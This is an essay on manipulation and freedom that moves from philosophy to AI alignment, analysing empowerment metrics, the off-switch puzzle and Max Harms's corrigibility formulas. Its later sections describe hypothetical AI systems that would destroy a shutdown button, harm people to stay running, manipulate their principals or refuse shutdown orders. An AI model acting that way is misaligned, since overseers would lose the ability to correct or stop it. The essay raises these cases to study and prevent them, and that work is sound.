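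Steering attention usually takes away the least. The woman knows that the north door is open, and if a friend asked which way she was going, she would remember it at once. Harms still counts it as manipulation to redirect someone's attention with true statements so that she is less able to think about something than she would otherwise have been. One chat about a café hardly does this. If the guard did it every evening for a year, she might get out of the habit of thinking about the north door, and then a good deal of her route home would be up to him. (Nudges, which arrange people's choices so as to steer them without forbidding anything, often work on attention too.)

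### Mistakes, secrets and filters

Affecting what the woman knows isn't enough to make her less free, since every conversation does that. Suppose the guard sincerely believes that the north door is locked when he tells her so. She believes the same thing as before and takes the same long walk, so she loses the same amount of power. But he isn't directing her, so on Pettit's account his mistake reduces her capacity to choose without subjecting her to his will. Sætra and Mills, by contrast, count negligence as interference, though not merely causing something. On their view, the guard has interfered with her if he could have checked by glancing down the corridor, but not if a faulty warning light misled him. If a colleague lied to him, knowing that he would pass it on, the colleague is the one controlling where she goes.

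Suppose the woman is deciding whether to take a job, and she would turn it down if she knew that her future boss was seriously ill. Keeping his illness secret doesn't make her less free, because he leaves her beliefs as they were and so isn't hindering her. If silence were enough to reduce her freedom, we would all be constraining each other with everything we kept to ourselves. This is a better explanation than the boss's right to keep his illness private. Pettit can't appeal to that right, because he thinks that a hindrance can take away freedom even when it is morally appropriate. It is different if she asks the boss directly and he says that he is perfectly well. He may still be justified, but he has now misrepresented the job to her.

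The last difficulty is that people need others to control their information. Nobody could read everything that bears on a decision, and *Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology* points out that having a great many options often makes people anxious rather than satisfied. So a librarian who picks out three good books on bridges from a shelf of two hundred helps the reader, even though the reader will never consider the other 197.

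Pettit's theory allows for this, because it counts only hindrances that don't depend on the person's own will. The reader asked for a selection, and can ask for more books or look at the shelf. But suppose the librarian leaves out every book that criticises the mayor's new bridge. The reader still gets three books, all of them accurate, and has no reason to suspect anything. Capasso treats narrowing people's options without telling them the reason as a way of manipulating them. But she thinks it matters more whether they can check what someone is doing to their choices and stop it.

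A filter is hard to check thoroughly, because the reader would have to read what it left out. But he can check a sample. If he took ten of the rejected books at random and four were about the mayor's mistakes, he would know to find another librarian. A filter threatens his freedom much more if he can't look at what it rejects, or if nobody has told him it exists.

### Freedom or the quality of choice?

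Sætra and Mills argue that psychological interference can reduce liberty even on the standard liberal view that liberty is the absence of interference by other people. They are concerned with companies and political parties that use personal data to learn each person's weaknesses and choose the words and timing most likely to influence her. In one of their examples, a party sends a voter pictures of people she admires and hints that they voted for it, but never asks her to do the same. The party could create different pictures and text for every voter.

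Their argument depends on a comparison with physical force. Suppose a strong man blocks an office door to keep a woman in. In theory she could push him aside, but she is too weak. Nobody would say that he has left her liberty intact and that her weakness merely makes it less valuable to her. Sætra and Mills ask why we should say this about someone who lacks the psychological strength to resist a skilled manipulator. They don't think open, rational persuasion reduces liberty. They also avoid Berlin's worry about people who claim to know what someone's higher self wants, because they object to how the party influences the voter, even if she ends up voting in her own best interests.

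According to Sætra and Mills, Karen Yeung holds that liberal theory gives little reason to object to such techniques if companies disclose them and users consent. They answer that consent isn't enough unless people understand what they are agreeing to. The guard's bulletin suggests why, since a company that discloses its methods in forty pages of small print may flood its users with information more than it informs them.

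Someone who holds a narrower view of negative liberty can reply that all this affects only the quality of a person's choice. The voter can still vote for any party she likes, even if she may choose badly or for reasons that would embarrass her if she knew them. Berlin distinguished liberty from the conditions that make it worth having, and good information seems to be one of those conditions. The comparison with the strong man also has a weakness, because his victim can't leave the office however hard she pushes, while the voter can vote for another party if she tries. The comparison works only if the pressure on the voter is too strong for her to resist, and experiments are needed to settle how strong such pressure is.

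The reply is fairly convincing about the pictures. The voter knows which parties are standing, and the pictures change how she feels about them, so if she has lost any freedom, it is because the party has influenced what she wants. But the reply is much less convincing about lies. Suppose the party uses the same data to find people likely to vote against it, and tells them that the election is on Thursday when it is really on Tuesday. The polling stations are open on Tuesday, and nobody would turn these people away, but they go on Thursday and find the doors locked. It would be strange to say that they had been free to vote all along and that only the quality of their choice had suffered. They knew who they wanted to vote for and tried to vote, but failed because the party had lied to them about the day.

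## What separates manipulation from advice, argument and teaching?

A party that tells voters the wrong day for an election is clearly not advising them, but most influence is harder to judge. When a friend tells the woman in the building that the café by the east door has good soup, he changes what she believes and perhaps which way she goes home. If every influence like this made people less free, nobody who lived among other people could be free. So anyone who thinks manipulation takes away freedom has to explain how it differs from the ordinary influence of friends, doctors and teachers.

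Most philosophers have looked for a narrower definition of manipulation than influence that is neither force nor rational persuasion, because that definition covers too much. For example, a man who dresses up for a job interview is neither forcing the interviewer nor reasoning with her. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, how he dresses on one occasion tells her very little about what he is usually like. Yet it would be odd to accuse him of manipulating her.

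It helps to have some cases on which their definitions disagree.

A doctor wants a patient to take pills for her blood pressure. Without them, her chance of a stroke in the next ten years is 4%, and with them it is 2%. The pills are cheap and rarely cause trouble, and she would choose to take them if she thought about it calmly. But the doctor doubts that a drop of two percentage points will persuade her, so he tells her that the pills would halve her risk, which is true, and describes at length a patient her age who can no longer speak after a stroke. She goes home frightened and takes the pills.

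An employer enrols all new staff in a pension and tells them so in their welcome letter. Anyone can leave by filling in a two-minute form. Most never think about it and stay in.

A man smokes, and his friend tells him that it will probably shorten his life. The man understands this the first time and asks his friend to drop the subject, but the friend repeats it at lunch every day for a month. The man eventually gives up cigarettes so that his friend will stop.

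### Getting round a person's reason

Most of what we call manipulation gives its victims plenty to think about, although many people say that manipulation bypasses reason. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Manipulation* (2025), imagines a father who wants his grown-up child to visit. The father reminds the child that he raised him for years, that it wasn't always fun, and that he may not live much longer. The child may lie awake all night thinking about this, so the father has hardly bypassed the child's reason. Bypassing reason does fit the popular idea of subliminal advertising, in which a message too brief to notice makes people buy a drink without thinking about it, but according to the encyclopedia, such advertising probably doesn't work nearly so well.

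Massimo Renzo suggests instead that a manipulator turns the victim's own reason against her. He interferes with her efforts to respond to the reasons she has, so that she does the wrong thing, or does the right thing for the wrong reason. This describes the father well if he is making his child feel guiltier than the child should feel. But perhaps the child ought to visit his lonely old father, even if the trip is bad for his career. Then the father may be reminding him of a moral reason while distracting him from a selfish one, and we would have to know which kind of reason matters here before we could say whether this is manipulation.

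Sunstein asks whether an influence engages people's capacity for reflective choice. In one of his examples, a credit card company advertises a low introductory rate alongside pictures of happy, elegant people with their new purchases. The pictures give people nothing to reflect on. The test works less well when a manipulator wants his victim to reflect. When the guard truthfully told the woman that a man had got stuck behind the north door, he would have welcomed her checking the story. We could say that he didn't engage her reflection honestly, but then we would also need an account of honesty. Sunstein doubts that any single definition will cover every case, and offers two in his book.

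### Tricks and pressure

In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle defined manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on things that matter less to the person's choice. Iago is the ideal example, because he gives Othello both a false belief and unjustified jealousy.

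Noggle meant the influencer's own standards. So if the guard sincerely believes that wolves surround the building, he isn't manipulating the woman when he makes her afraid to go outside. Other philosophers, such as Jason Hanna, ask whether her fear is actually misplaced. If it is, the guard is manipulating her without knowing it. Noggle's version seems closer to how we talk about lying, since we don't call people liars for saying something false that they believe.

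Either way, the definition doesn't fit a teenager who nags her parents for a new phone, because she doesn't trick them and they know what she wants.

Nagging fits better with the idea that manipulation is pressure too weak to count as coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a patient who isn't convinced that he needs a drug but takes it because his doctor will be upset if he doesn't. He could refuse, though it would be awkward. But this account doesn't cover Iago, who manipulates Othello without putting pressure on him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most defenders of the account claim only that some manipulation is pressure.

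Noggle (2025), in *Manipulation*, now argues that trickery and pressure both work by getting people to make mistakes. This would explain why we call both manipulation, which simply defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure does not. A trick gives someone a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. Pressure gets someone to act against their better judgement, as the parents do if they buy the phone while thinking that they shouldn't.

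But people who give in to pressure aren't always making a mistake. Suppose a man says he will end a friendship unless his friend lends him her car. She values the friendship much more than a day with the car, so she lends it. Given what he is like, this may be sensible, yet his behaviour is a standard example of emotional blackmail. Noggle could say that this is a small threat rather than manipulation, but he would then have to say the same about many of the cases that made pressure seem important.

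### Hidden and careless influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Their definition works best for cases like the pictures a political party might tailor to each voter, since a voter never sees what the party shows her neighbour. But it fails for nagging and for many guilt trips. A grown-up son who books a flight because his father made him feel guilty probably knows what his father was doing.

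According to Michael Klenk, someone manipulates people when he tries to influence them without caring whether his method shows them any reason to do what he wants. He may tell the truth if it works, and he may not mind people seeing what he is doing. Klenk's account is useful when nobody planned the result. Suppose a company's software tries out different notifications and keeps whichever ones make people stay on its website longest. Some of those may play on loneliness, though no one at the company chose them for that. We can still say that the company was careless about how it influenced people. But the man in his interview suit probably doesn't care whether the suit gives anyone a reason to hire him, so on Klenk's account he may be a manipulator after all.

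Shlomo Cohen concludes in a 2025 book that no definition of manipulation will work. He thinks we call an influence manipulation when it seems apt to describe it as operating a person like a machine. Many features can make that description apt, such as playing on someone's weaknesses or concealing what one is doing, and none is essential. He also thinks that manipulation isn't typically bad, because so much of it smooths over awkwardness between people. Cohen may well be right about how we use the word. But if manipulation includes putting a shy guest at ease, we can know that someone has been manipulated and still know little about whether she is less free.

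The table shows whether the doctor, the employer and the persistent friend are manipulators on each account.

| Manipulation as | Doctor | Pension default | Friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | No, the patient thinks about what he says | Yes, for staff who never think about it | No, the man understands the argument |
| Subverting reason | Yes, if fear sways her more than the risk warrants | Probably not, since staff can weigh it up undisturbed | Yes, the man does the right thing for the wrong reason |
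| Not engaging reflective choice | Largely | Yes, unless the letter makes staff stop and think | Not at first, but yes by the end |
| Trickery | Yes, if the doctor thinks her fear is excessive | No, unless it misleads staff about the scheme | No |
| Pressure | No, refusing the pills costs her nothing | Hardly, since leaving takes two minutes | Yes |
| Causing a mistake | Yes, if her fear is excessive | Only if staying in through inattention is a mistake | Only if the man acts against his better judgement |
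| Hidden influence | Yes, unless she could easily notice the framing | Mostly no, because the letter explains it | No |
| Carelessness about reasons | Yes, if he chose his words only for their effect | Yes, if the employer doesn't care whether staff see why they should save | Yes, once repeating it adds nothing |

The doctor fares worst, even though the pills are good for his patient. Sunstein thinks a manipulative act can be good, and mentions a doctor who manipulates a patient to protect her health. *Evaluating Manipulation (2025)* gives a practical reason to be wary of this. Outsiders who make people's choices for them often lack information those people have. The doctor knows more about strokes than his patient does, but he may not know that she repairs roofs for a living, which matters if the pills sometimes make people dizzy.

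Moti Gorin's suggestion that manipulation deliberately fails to track reasons explains what is wrong with the doctor's method. Suppose the pills had cut her risk from 0.04% to 0.02%. They would then prevent one stroke per 5,000 patients instead of one per fifty. The doctor could still have said truthfully that they would halve her risk, and the story about the other patient would have been just as frightening. His method would have got her to take the pills whether or not she had much reason to. Similarly, the friend could probably have nagged the man into giving up something harmless.

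Whether a method works only when the reasons are good seems to matter more for freedom than whether it counts as "manipulation". If it works equally well whatever the reasons are, the person using it decides what the other person will do. The other person can rely on a method that works only when the reasons are good without giving up that control. A suit worn to an interview also works whatever the candidate is like, but interviewers expect it and allow for it, so it gives the candidate very little control over them. On this view, how much freedom someone loses depends on how far the influence determines what she does, and there needn't be a sharp line.

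### Nudges

The pension default is a nudge, Richard Thaler and Sunstein's term for a subtle influence meant to improve people's choices. A cafeteria manager who puts the fruit at eye level is nudging customers to eat it. A surgeon can nudge a patient towards an operation by saying that 90% of patients survive it rather than that 10% die, since some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree when they hear the first figure.

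On the pure negative view, nudges preserve people's freedom because they leave their options open. The philosopher Sarah Buss similarly argues that manipulation doesn't undermine people's autonomy, because it doesn't stop them from choosing and usually depends on their making a choice. She adds that much manipulation is harmless or even valuable, as in courtship. The woman who was told that the north door was locked did choose the east door herself, but the lie still took away some of her control over her journey.

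So the option to leave the pension scheme doesn't by itself show that the default respects staff's freedom. It matters more that the employer tells them by letter what it has done, and that they can undo it in two minutes. If they could leave only by handing in a form on the third Tuesday of the month, they would formally have the same options but much less control. Sunstein calls such obstacles "sludge".

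Suppose the employer keeps the letter and the easy form but puts the money into his own company's shares, because he wants to push up their price. The default still works because people don't get round to changing it. He is treating his staff worse, but if the letter says plainly where the money goes, he doesn't seem to have taken more of their freedom. If the share scheme is objectionable because it puts staff under his control, the sensible pension is also objectionable to some extent for the same reason.

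Defenders of nudges reply that somebody has to set a default, just as the surgeon has to mention one of the figures first. Since people will be influenced either way, they argue, we may as well influence them for the better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the story of a man on a crowded underground train on his way to a job interview. He is bound to bump into other passengers, and he uses this as cover to shove a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse the shove.

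The story shows that "some influence is inevitable" is too weak an excuse. It counts less against the pension, because the man didn't have to use his elbows, whereas the employer's scheme must have some outcome for people who do nothing. The employer could make everyone tick a box before their first payday. That would steer them less, although some might prefer not to have to think about it.

### Old birds and poultry-keepers

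All of this is harder to apply to children, because they don't yet have settled values that a teacher could respect or override. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis imagines a generation with enough scientific power to decide what everyone after it will value. He calls the few people in charge the Conditioners. Later generations might have wonderful machines, but the Conditioners would already have determined how those machines would be used. Lewis concludes that humanity's growing power over nature is really the power of some people over others, especially of earlier generations over later ones.

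Teachers have always shaped their pupils' values, but Lewis thinks good teachers answer to the same standard as their pupils, an objective moral law he calls the Tao. He compares teachers who pass it on to old birds teaching young birds to fly. The Conditioners recognise no such law, and he compares them to poultry-keepers, who make the birds one way or another for purposes of their own. Lewis also describes a Roman father who teaches his son that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. The father is sharing the truth as he sees it if he believes this, but he is conditioning his son if he merely finds it useful for young men to believe it.

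The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes Lewis's worry seriously, partly because people who build advanced AI might one day be in the Conditioners' position. But he complains that Lewis never says what we should do if there is no Tao. If teaching values without one is tyranny, then pretending to believe in it won't make anybody free, and ordinary parents and friends would be tyrants as well as the Conditioners.

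Carlsmith admits that people who reject objective morality have trouble distinguishing moral argument from conditioning. They can try to show others only what follows from the values those others already have. But parents deciding whether to teach a young child to share can't find out whether she is an egoist at heart, because she probably has no settled values yet. Carlsmith describes a child as something between a lump of clay and a fully formed agent, and thinks adults are still partly clay.

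The story of the Roman father can be told without the Tao, though. In Noggle's terms, the cynical father is trying to give his son an attitude that the father thinks is unwarranted, and the sincere father isn't. The political theorist Keith Dowding would rule out the cynic for a similar reason, because he thinks persuaders in a democracy shouldn't appeal to reasons they don't accept or emotions they don't share. A father who thinks that all values are human inventions can still admire courage, try to live by it, and teach his son to admire it without manipulating him.

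Teaching a child values without manipulating her takes more than sincerity, because a cult leader may believe every word he says. The child also needs to learn how to question her teachers. If a mother teaches her daughter to share, and also to ask for reasons and judge them, then at fifteen the girl can argue that her mother gives too much away. The cult leader's pupils can't challenge him like this if he has taught them that doubt is a sin. A good moral education can therefore start before a child is old enough to consent to it, as long as it makes her better able to question it later.

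Carlsmith also denies that people are less free just because somebody chose their values in advance. Suppose he can create either Alice, who will care only about making paperclips, or Bob, who will love joy. Whichever one he creates will get a machine that can make either paperclips or joy. He creates Bob because he wants joy, and Bob chooses it. Carlsmith says Bob is as free as anyone, since his choice comes from his own motives and reasoning, and nobody has caged or threatened him. Nobody has changed Bob's values either, whereas breaking into Alice's house at night and altering her brain would change hers.

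This is convincing in Bob's case, because he had no earlier wishes for anyone to override. It doesn't excuse the guard, because the woman already existed and wanted to go home. Raising a child falls in between, because her parents are partly creating her values and partly changing them. A two-year-old may want to keep all the toys, but she has hardly thought about property. If her parents still don't let her argue back as she gets older, her upbringing increasingly resembles the guard's project.

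### Is the distinction just a confusion?

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), Steven Byrnes argues that the distinction between advice and manipulation may not be real. Byrnes works on the safety of future AI systems that would resemble the human brain, and he had hoped to find a precise definition of manipulation to build into them.

Byrnes thinks our ordinary idea of manipulation depends on a mistaken picture of free will, in which each person contains a self whose wants have no causes. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the act back past Ahmed to Bob's will and conclude that Bob was really the one acting. But Bob's wants have causes too, like everyone's. In his view, the better we can predict a person, the less sense it makes to ask whether an action came from her or from whatever shaped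 her.

Byrnes adds that whether we call something "counsel" or "manipulation" depends partly on whether we like it. People who learn how to influence others tend to describe themselves as inspiring or charismatic, and he notes that a famous book on the subject is called *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, with "influence" rather than "manipulate" in the title. He worries that an AI system could gradually change what people value while regarding everything it did as helpful advice.

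Some replies to Byrnes's essay show that we can describe much manipulation without assuming an uncaused self. One commenter defines deceptive manipulation as telling someone something false or incomplete, which predictably gives them a false belief that they then act on in a way that serves the manipulator. Everything in this description has ordinary causes. Byrnes answers that even if we don't mention free will in a particular example, a lifetime of thinking in those terms still influences our concept of manipulation. That may be true, but a concept with confused origins can still refer to something real. Byrnes himself says that many of our intuitive ideas about physics correspond imperfectly to things that physicists can define.

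Carlsmith's view of freedom supports the reply. If a choice can have causes and still be a person's own, we need to ask what kind of causes it had, and whether they would have led her to choose differently if her reasons had been different.

Whether we like the result doesn't separate advice from manipulation either. Suppose a woman has decided, after much thought, to leave an abusive partner, but is tempted to go back. A friend plays on her guilt to stop her. Most of us would be glad that it worked, but we would still call it manipulation and think it better if he had found another way. The same goes for the doctor and his frightening story. If "manipulation" just meant influence we disapprove of, it would be hard to explain why we also use the word for influence we are glad of.

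These replies are strongest about beliefs, because there is usually a fact that makes a belief right or wrong. It is harder to say when someone has changed another person's basic values in a bad way, and Byrnes cares most about this part of the problem. He rejects the idea that an adviser should have no stake in what people end up wanting, because a good adviser has to care whether people understand the advice. He wants an AI system to notice where people are confused and work out how to correct them, but when their beliefs change, their desires may change too. One commenter suggests that the system could aim for people to understand the evidence fully, rather than to reach any particular conclusion.

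In another reply, Max Harms gives an example that is a hard case for this suggestion. He is happy for an AI system to tell him that a shop has closed, which changes only his plans, but he doesn't want it to tell him intense stories about pigs suffering and so change how much he cares about pigs. Even if the stories are true, a speaker who only wants Harms to understand what happens on farms should stop once Harms understands, whether or not he goes on eating bacon, while a speaker who wants him to give up bacon will keep telling worse stories until he does. But it isn't obvious when the first speaker should stop, because someone who can recite every fact about how pigs suffer and feels nothing may not have fully understood their suffering.

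## Can an AI system be designed to leave people's choices free?

We could try to make an AI system respect people's freedom by telling it to increase their power. A system with this goal wouldn't lock the woman in the building, and it would have a reason to unlock any locked door. But it might still lie to her or change what she wants, because the best-known measures of power depend on what a person could do, not on how she decides.

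### Measuring exits in bits

One such measure is empowerment, which the computer scientists Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It treats a person's actions as signals sent and later outcomes as the message received. Her empowerment is the channel capacity between the two, which is the most information her actions could carry about what happens. Its unit is the bit, the amount of information that settles one yes-or-no question. If every action has a definite result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results an observer could tell apart (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026, *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*).

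Suppose we count only which exit the woman leaves by. With all four doors open, she can bring about four different results, so her empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If the guard locks two doors, her empowerment falls to log₂ 2, or 1 bit.

Suppose the guard leaves every door unlocked but tells her that the north and west doors are locked. Her empowerment is still 2 bits, because channel capacity is a maximum over everything she might do, and she might push a door that she thinks won't open. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe this maximum as a way to score a situation, not a model of what the person will do. Her empowerment would also still be 2 bits if the guard spent weeks making her want to stay, because the definition doesn't include what she wants.

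Alexander Turner and colleagues measure power differently. They imagine many goals that someone might have, work out how well she could achieve each one if she acted perfectly, and take the average. If each exit is worth a random amount between 0 and 1 to the woman, the best of four exits is worth 0.8 on average, and the best of two about 0.67. Locking two doors therefore reduces her power, but lying about them doesn't, because her power is calculated as if she always picks the best door, whatever anyone has told her.

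A measure by Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham handles lies better. For each goal a person might have, they calculate how likely she would be to reach it if she pursued it, given a model of how she really behaves. They raise each of these probabilities to a power, add them up and take the base-2 logarithm. If the woman would never try a door that she believed was locked, her chance of leaving by the north or west door is zero, so the guard's lie reduces her score from 2 to 1, just as two locks would. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) likewise includes what people know about an AI system's actions in its measure. But making her want to stay still wouldn't lower her score, because the score depends on what would happen if she wanted to leave by the north door, and in that case she would leave by it.

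| | Empowerment | Turner's measure | Heitzig and Potham's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four doors are open | 2 bits | 0.80 | 2 |
| Two doors are locked | 1 bit | 0.67 | 1 |
| All are open, but she believes that two are locked | 2 bits | 0.80 | 1 |
| All are open, but she wants to stay | 2 bits | 0.80 | 2 |

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) points out that empowerment, as a goal for an AI system, also leaves out people's limited rationality, whether they reach their goals, and how to combine the power of several people. Suppose an assistant could either unlock the woman's two locked doors or give her a panel of ten switches for coloured lamps. The doors would add 1 bit, while the panel would let her make 1,024 patterns of light, or 10 bits. An assistant that maximised her empowerment would install the panel and leave the doors locked. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues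 prove that such an assistant can prefer giving people influence over things that don't matter to any goal they might have.

A system that maximises a person's options can also have a reason to manipulate her. Suppose a woman is thinking of giving away her savings and entering a convent. This may be a good decision, but it would leave her with far fewer options next year, so the system meets its goal better if it talks her out of it. It might do better still if she never made up her mind about anything, since most commitments close off options.

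Jacob Cannell, who argued in 2022 that empowerment was almost all we need to align AI, accepts part of this. Replying to Byrnes, he wrote that being empowered isn't the same as not being manipulated, and that manipulating people might be the best way for a system to maximise their long-term potential. He thinks any approach to alignment faces this trade-off, as do parents. The comparison with parents isn't very reassuring, because we expect parents to stop making that trade-off for their children once they grow up.

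### Who controls the off switch?

A system has a stronger reason to manipulate people when their decisions affect its goals. Harms illustrates this with a puzzle that his institute published in 2015. An AI system gets one point for every paperclip it makes. It acts first, then a human decides whether to press a shutdown button, and then it acts again. Its designers want the button to work, so the system gets 100 points for shutting down if the human presses it. The system loses 100 points if it ignores or destroys the button.

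This system will shut down when somebody presses the button. But suppose it could make a million paperclips by staying on, and there is an even chance that the human will press the button. It can expect about 500,050 points if it leaves her alone and a million if it makes sure that she never presses it. So it has a strong reason to encase the button in concrete or to kill everyone who could reach it. If it could make only ten paperclips, it would do best to press the button itself and collect its 100 points.

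Replacing the button with a spoken command doesn't solve the problem, since the system could paralyse people to keep them quiet or frighten them into telling it to stop. Harms concludes that getting a system to obey the command is easier than stopping it from controlling whether anyone gives the command.

The paper that presents the puzzle also considers making the system indifferent to the button. If someone presses the button and the system shuts down, the system gets as many points as it would have expected if nobody had pressed it. The system then expects a million points either way, so it has nothing to gain by influencing whether someone presses the button.

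Indifference to the button removes only one motive for manipulation. People can interfere with paperclip production in many ways besides pressing a button, so the system might still release a bioweapon to stop them, or persuade them that it is their ally. It also has no reason to repair a broken button, to tell the human something that would make her want to press it, or to build the same indifference into any new AI systems it creates.

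Harms suggests scoring the system on its relationship with the principal instead of on paperclips:

- It gets 50 points if the principal exists and can give commands that reflect her preferences.
- It gets 100 points if it follows her commands, including a command to shut down.
- It loses 200 points if it manipulates her, which here includes disabling or killing her.

Suppose the principal tells the system to make paperclips and later tells it to stop. If it stops, it gets 150 points. If it openly ignores her, it gets 50. If it tricks her into letting it carry on, it gets at most −50, even if it makes a million paperclips. So this system would shut down rather than manipulate her.

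The rule works in the puzzle because it already contains the word "manipulates", which Harms knows he hasn't defined. He also sees that a flat penalty is too crude, because almost anything the system does has some tiny chance of affecting what the principal values. If every such effect counted, the system would lose 200 points even for a greeting. He therefore tried to replace the rule with something that comes in degrees.

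### Harms's formula

Harms starts by measuring how much power someone has over a part of the world. He compares what happens when she acts on her actual values, *v*, with what happens when her action comes from values picked at random, *v*′. He judges both results by her actual values:

local power = E[*v*(*d*)] − E[*v*(*d*′)]

Here *d* is the outcome when her action comes from *v*, *d*′ is the outcome when it comes from *v*′, and E is the average. In both parts of the formula, everything else in the world responds as if her values were *v*′. So it doesn't count as her power when somebody reads her mind and gives her what she wants regardless of what she does.

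In Harms's example, Queen Alice values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50, on a scale from −100 to 100. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Her careless servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each of the other dishes 15% of the time. She therefore gets pizza 64.5% of the time and each of the others 17.75% of the time, which is worth 44.5 on average. If her orders came from random tastes, she would get each dish equally often, which is worth about 13.3. Her local power over dinner is the difference, about 31.

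With perfect servants, the formula's value rises to about 57. It falls to zero if the servants watch Alice's face and always bring her favourite, whatever she orders, even though she eats pizza every night. It is also zero if they force her to order pizza whatever her tastes are, because her orders then no longer depend on her values. So the formula correctly gives a low value when someone controls what Alice does without changing what she likes.

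To get from local power to power in general, Harms averages it over a fixed range of values that someone might have, giving more weight to simple ones. He then defines a system's empowerment of its principal (not the same thing as channel capacity) as the power she has under its policy, *π*, minus the power she would have under the null policy, *π*₀, in which the system does nothing:

empowerment(*π*) = E[power | *π*] − E[power | *π*₀]

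He uses a fixed range of values because, if he used the values the principal is actually likely to have, the system could raise its score by making her values more random. But with a fixed range, her actual values don't affect the score. Suppose the servants would rather cook broccoli, so they condition Alice until she likes broccoli as much as she used to like pizza, and dislikes pizza as much as she used to dislike broccoli. With perfect servants, her local power over dinner is 57 both before and after. Harms says a system that could give its principal more power by completely reshaping her values would do so, and he calls this really bad.

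He therefore multiplies empowerment by the similarity between the values she is likely to have under the system's policy and the values she would be likely to have if it did nothing:

corrigibility(*π*) = empowerment(*π*) × sim(P(*V* | *π*), P(*V* | *π*₀))

P(*V* | *π*) is the probability of each set of values she might have under *π*. The similarity, sim, is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap.

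Suppose a system could increase its principal's power by 40 without affecting her values, or by 60 in a way that reduced the similarity to a half. It would score 40 for leaving her values alone and 30 for changing them, so it would leave them alone. But if changing her values increased her power by 90, it would score 45 for changing them, and so it would. The formula penalizes manipulation but doesn't forbid it, and a sufficiently capable system might often be able to increase her power by enough to outweigh the penalty.

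### Are manipulation and disempowerment the same thing?

Harms has suggested that handcuffs, a blocked path and a false belief can all count as manipulation. Each can stop a person from changing the world to fit her values.

But he also notes that psychological manipulation can go further than any physical obstacle, because it can change what a person wants. Queen Alice's servants changed her values, and she still got exactly what she ordered for dinner.

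His own formula for manipulation treats the two as separate:

manipulation(*π*) = (1 + max(0, −empowerment(*π*))) ÷ sim(P(*V* | *π*), P(*V* | *π*₀)) − 1

If a system takes away 10 units of its principal's power and doesn't change her values, its manipulation score is 11 ÷ 1 − 1, or 10. If it takes away no power but reduces the similarity of her values from 1 to 0.5, its score is 1 ÷ 0.5 − 1, or 1. If manipulation were only disempowerment, the second score would be zero.

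Measuring power against the values a person used to have would not save the equation, because every change of mind would then count as a loss of power. The old Alice wanted pizza and can no longer get it, because the new Alice keeps ordering broccoli, so in a sense the servants have disempowered the old Alice. But the old Alice would have lost the same power if she had given up pizza after reading an honest book about nutrition. We would still need a way to tell which changes were manipulative.

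Disempowerment and manipulation overlap. Handcuffs disempower someone without manipulating her, at least as most people use the word. The guard's lie does both, while conditioning the woman to want to stay only manipulates her. This fits Harms's own definition of freedom, which treats manipulation separately from power, and it explains why a system that only tries to increase people's power can leave them less free.

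### Comparing with a system that does nothing

Harms himself pointed out a drawback of measuring manipulation against the null policy. Suppose a principal asks about the history of philosophy. A good answer would increase her power from 40 to 42, but it would also change what she cares about, lowering the similarity to 0.9. The answer scores 42 × 0.9 = 37.8, so the system scores higher by saying nothing. The formula applies the same penalty to this answer as to brainwashing that changes her values by the same amount.

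One reader raised a worse problem, in which a cult is recruiting the principal and she asks the system to protect her. The cult would succeed if the system did nothing, so the system scores highest when she ends up with the values the cult would have given her. Harms agreed, and added that the system couldn't even let her use general-purpose tools, such as a fortress, to keep manipulators away. In the extreme case, it might manipulate her on the cult's behalf. He called this version "obviously inadequate".

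His suggested repair is to compare her values with what they would be if the system froze only for a moment. He imagines a system that tosses a quantum coin every minute and does nothing for that minute if it gets a particular, fantastically unlikely result. After one idle minute, her values would be roughly what they are now. The system could then build her a fortress when she asked for one, because it would no longer be comparing her values with those she would have after years of the cult's influence.

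This solves the problem of the cult, but it also makes slow manipulation like the guard's easier. If each minute of conversation reduces the similarity by one part in ten thousand, the system loses only a ten-thousandth of its score in each minute, however far her values drift over a year.

Another reader proposed giving each instruction a budget of influence. A request to learn philosophy would allow as much influence as teaching it ordinarily involves. The system shouldn't choose its explanations to change the student's mind, but it shouldn't try to keep her mind unchanged either. Harms liked the idea, but worried that a system might trade its budget to a propagandist in return for resources. The system would have to use the budget as people normally expect when they ask for a philosophy lesson, which is hard to write into a formula.

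If the system adds up its principal's power over time, the off-switch problem also returns. Shutting down would deprive her future selves of a useful servant, and Harms notes that, for their sake, the system might refuse her order to shut down.

### The minus sign

Harms warned from the start that his formula was surely wrong, and about a year later he found it was much worse than he had thought. A system can increase local power by improving the outcome in the added part of the formula or by worsening the outcome in the subtracted part. In the subtracted part, the person's action always comes from the same values that the rest of the world responds to. A powerful system could therefore obey people when their actions didn't match their values, and make the world as terrible as it could when their actions did match.

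On Queen Alice's scale, for example, always giving her pizza is worth 80, and subtracting the ordinary baseline of about 13 leaves a score of 67. If the system lowers the baseline to −100, the score rises to 180. In real life people's actions usually match their values, so they would usually get the terrible world.

Harms considered simply dropping the part with the minus sign. But if the principal's orders were ambiguous, the system would then do whatever suited most of the values she might have, which could include gathering power for itself. He has since discarded the formula except as a cautionary tale. (He says in his defence that none of the other researchers who read it seemed to notice the mistake either.)

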